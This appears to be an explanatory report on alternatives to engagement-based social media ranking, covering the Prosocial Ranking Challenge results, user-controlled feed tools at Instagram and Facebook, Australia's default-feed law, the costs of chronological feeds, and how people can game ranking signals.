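The largest public test of alternative rankings began as a competition, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It received 21 first-round entries, and its judges picked eight finalists, who had a month to prepare their algorithms for real use. Three of these algorithms were tested in the experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues described earlier. The organisers added two more, based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two tests.

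| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
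| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation, but Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the idea behind Community Notes, had no clear effect on its own. The two Jigsaw rankings didn't differ significantly from each other, so Stray and colleagues can only suggest that moving hostile posts down adds to the effect of moving constructive ones up.

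Of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which makes a biased comparison less likely. But polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level. An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes the polarisation finding more credible.

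The results for engagement are more surprising. Across the five rankings, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform's existing ranking is the best compromise between business and social goals. But the gain on X is small and was measured only on computers. A company would also want to know whether people came back more often and saw more advertisements.

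Users' experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of survey answers, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts users valued. Add News did well on polarisation but badly on satisfaction, so whether a platform kept it might depend on which of the two it was ranking for.

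### Tools that let users steer the feed

Instead of choosing a new objective for everyone, a platform can let each user adjust the feed. Instagram does this with a tool called Your Algorithm, which it began testing on short videos in October 2025, added to the Explore page in April 2026 and extended to the main feed in June 2026. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, the user starts with a list of topics Instagram has inferred from her activity, and her changes to the list help the system revise its settings for her.

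Facebook went further in October and let people direct their feeds with written prompts, as MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports. Participants in the 2024 workshop had foreseen such tools but doubted that many people would write whole sentences, because few use simpler controls.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a post, apparently by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, that gives a reason for such tools. The post argues that people feel less in control as software gets better at predicting what they want. But it adds that recommending content from unfamiliar accounts has worked, and that the major apps would be much less important without it.

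Some research tools let users choose qualities as well as topics. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. A language model judges the posts.

In an invented example, a woman tells her app that she wants more gardening videos. The app has two for her, a lesson on pruning and a clip of a man sawing down his neighbour's hedge. The classifier scores the lesson 0.9 for usefulness and the clip 0.1.

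| Video | Predicted engagement | Doubled because she chose gardening | Predicted engagement + 0.1 × usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning lesson | 0.07 | 0.14 | **0.16** |
| Hedge clip | **0.12** | **0.24** | 0.13 |

If she chooses a topic, she sees more gardening videos, but the hedge clip still ranks above the lesson because predicted engagement decides the order within the topic. The lesson comes first when she chooses a value instead, because that adds a new term to the score. Instagram's tool probably works more like choosing a topic, since its list consists of topics, but the company's description doesn't make clear how the list affects the score.

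Neither method changes the metric a platform uses to decide whether to launch a feature. A platform could give people full control over their ranking scores and still withdraw the feature if an A/B test showed that they used the app less.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Platforms can get more people to use their controls by prompting them or making the buttons easier to find, and one platform at the workshop increased use up to tenfold. Defaults can matter even more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when hiding was the default.

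The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* announced a plan in September 2026 that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed with either personalised recommendations or posts from the accounts they follow. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but they can return people to recommendations every time they open the app. Under the Australian plan, apps would have to keep the user's choice.

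Parliament passed the wider law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November. The lower house voted for it by 97 to 43, according to McGuirk's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), and the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The vote did not immediately change anyone's app. The September draft contained no feed choice, only a power for the communications minister to require "user empowerment tools", according to *Digital Duty of Care*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the government still has to make the detailed rules, and that the wider duty has a 12-month transition.

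The law is often overstated as turning off the algorithm. Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, reports that the minister, Anika Wells, has said recommendations won't be "opt-in" by default. The government's description of the other feed also specifies only whose posts appear in it, not their order, so a platform might still rank friends' posts by predicted engagement. The Lighthouse's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* compares this option to feeds before 2016, but the comparison would be accurate only if the rules also required chronological order.

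The United States government objected in September to possible rules such as "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems", which it called rigid. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's answer that Australians could now "decide themselves" what they see, "rather than someone in the United States deciding". Mallesons says that people may have to accept all personalised recommendations or have none, and that it is unclear whether a platform could offer something in between.

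### What removing the ranking costs

Three tests of mostly chronological feeds show how much activity a platform can lose.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days and still falling |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 20% and 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, long-term group started in 2016 | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |

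These are losses for the company. Whether users also lose depends on how much they valued the time they no longer spent on the feed, which the tests didn't measure.

Chronological feeds can also have a higher rate of abusive posts. For people in Twitter's long-term group, the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8 per cent higher than for other users. If that rate is a share of the tweets they saw, they still saw about a third fewer abusive tweets in total, because they saw 38 per cent fewer tweets overall (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). A law meant to reduce exposure to abuse could therefore succeed even if a larger share of posts was abusive.

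The tests also couldn't show how people who post would adapt if a whole country switched. In a purely chronological feed, an account that posts forty times a day appears forty times, so the obvious way to gain attention is to post more often.

### Gaming and the choice of values

Every alternative to engagement can be exploited too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported tweets to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit the weight of such signals, and some have explored giving each user a trust score. Bridging is harder to cheat because a note needs support from both sides. But an organised group could have some members rate other notes as their opponents would, so that the software classifies them as being on the other side.

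A measure can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier when they found that it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used the classifier, people would soon have learned to pad their comments.

Better measurement wouldn't settle what a feed should reward. Bridging rewards agreement, which isn't the same as truth. If a newspaper proves that a popular mayor took bribes and her supporters refuse to believe it, a bridging algorithm may rank the story below a harmless post about the town fair. Stray and colleagues accept that ranking posts to change attitudes raises "serious ethical and political questions", and answer that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. But their rankings also made people feel cooler towards their own party, which a party organiser might consider a harm.

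Surveys give users a say in the ranking, but the company chooses the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try different wordings until they find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. User controls have a milder version of the same problem, since researchers drew up the list of 78 values and Instagram writes the first draft of each person's topics.

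Someone has to choose whose values count in these alternatives, as critics rightly say, but ranking by engagement requires the same kind of choice. In 2018, for example, someone at Facebook decided that a significant comment should count as much as thirty likes.
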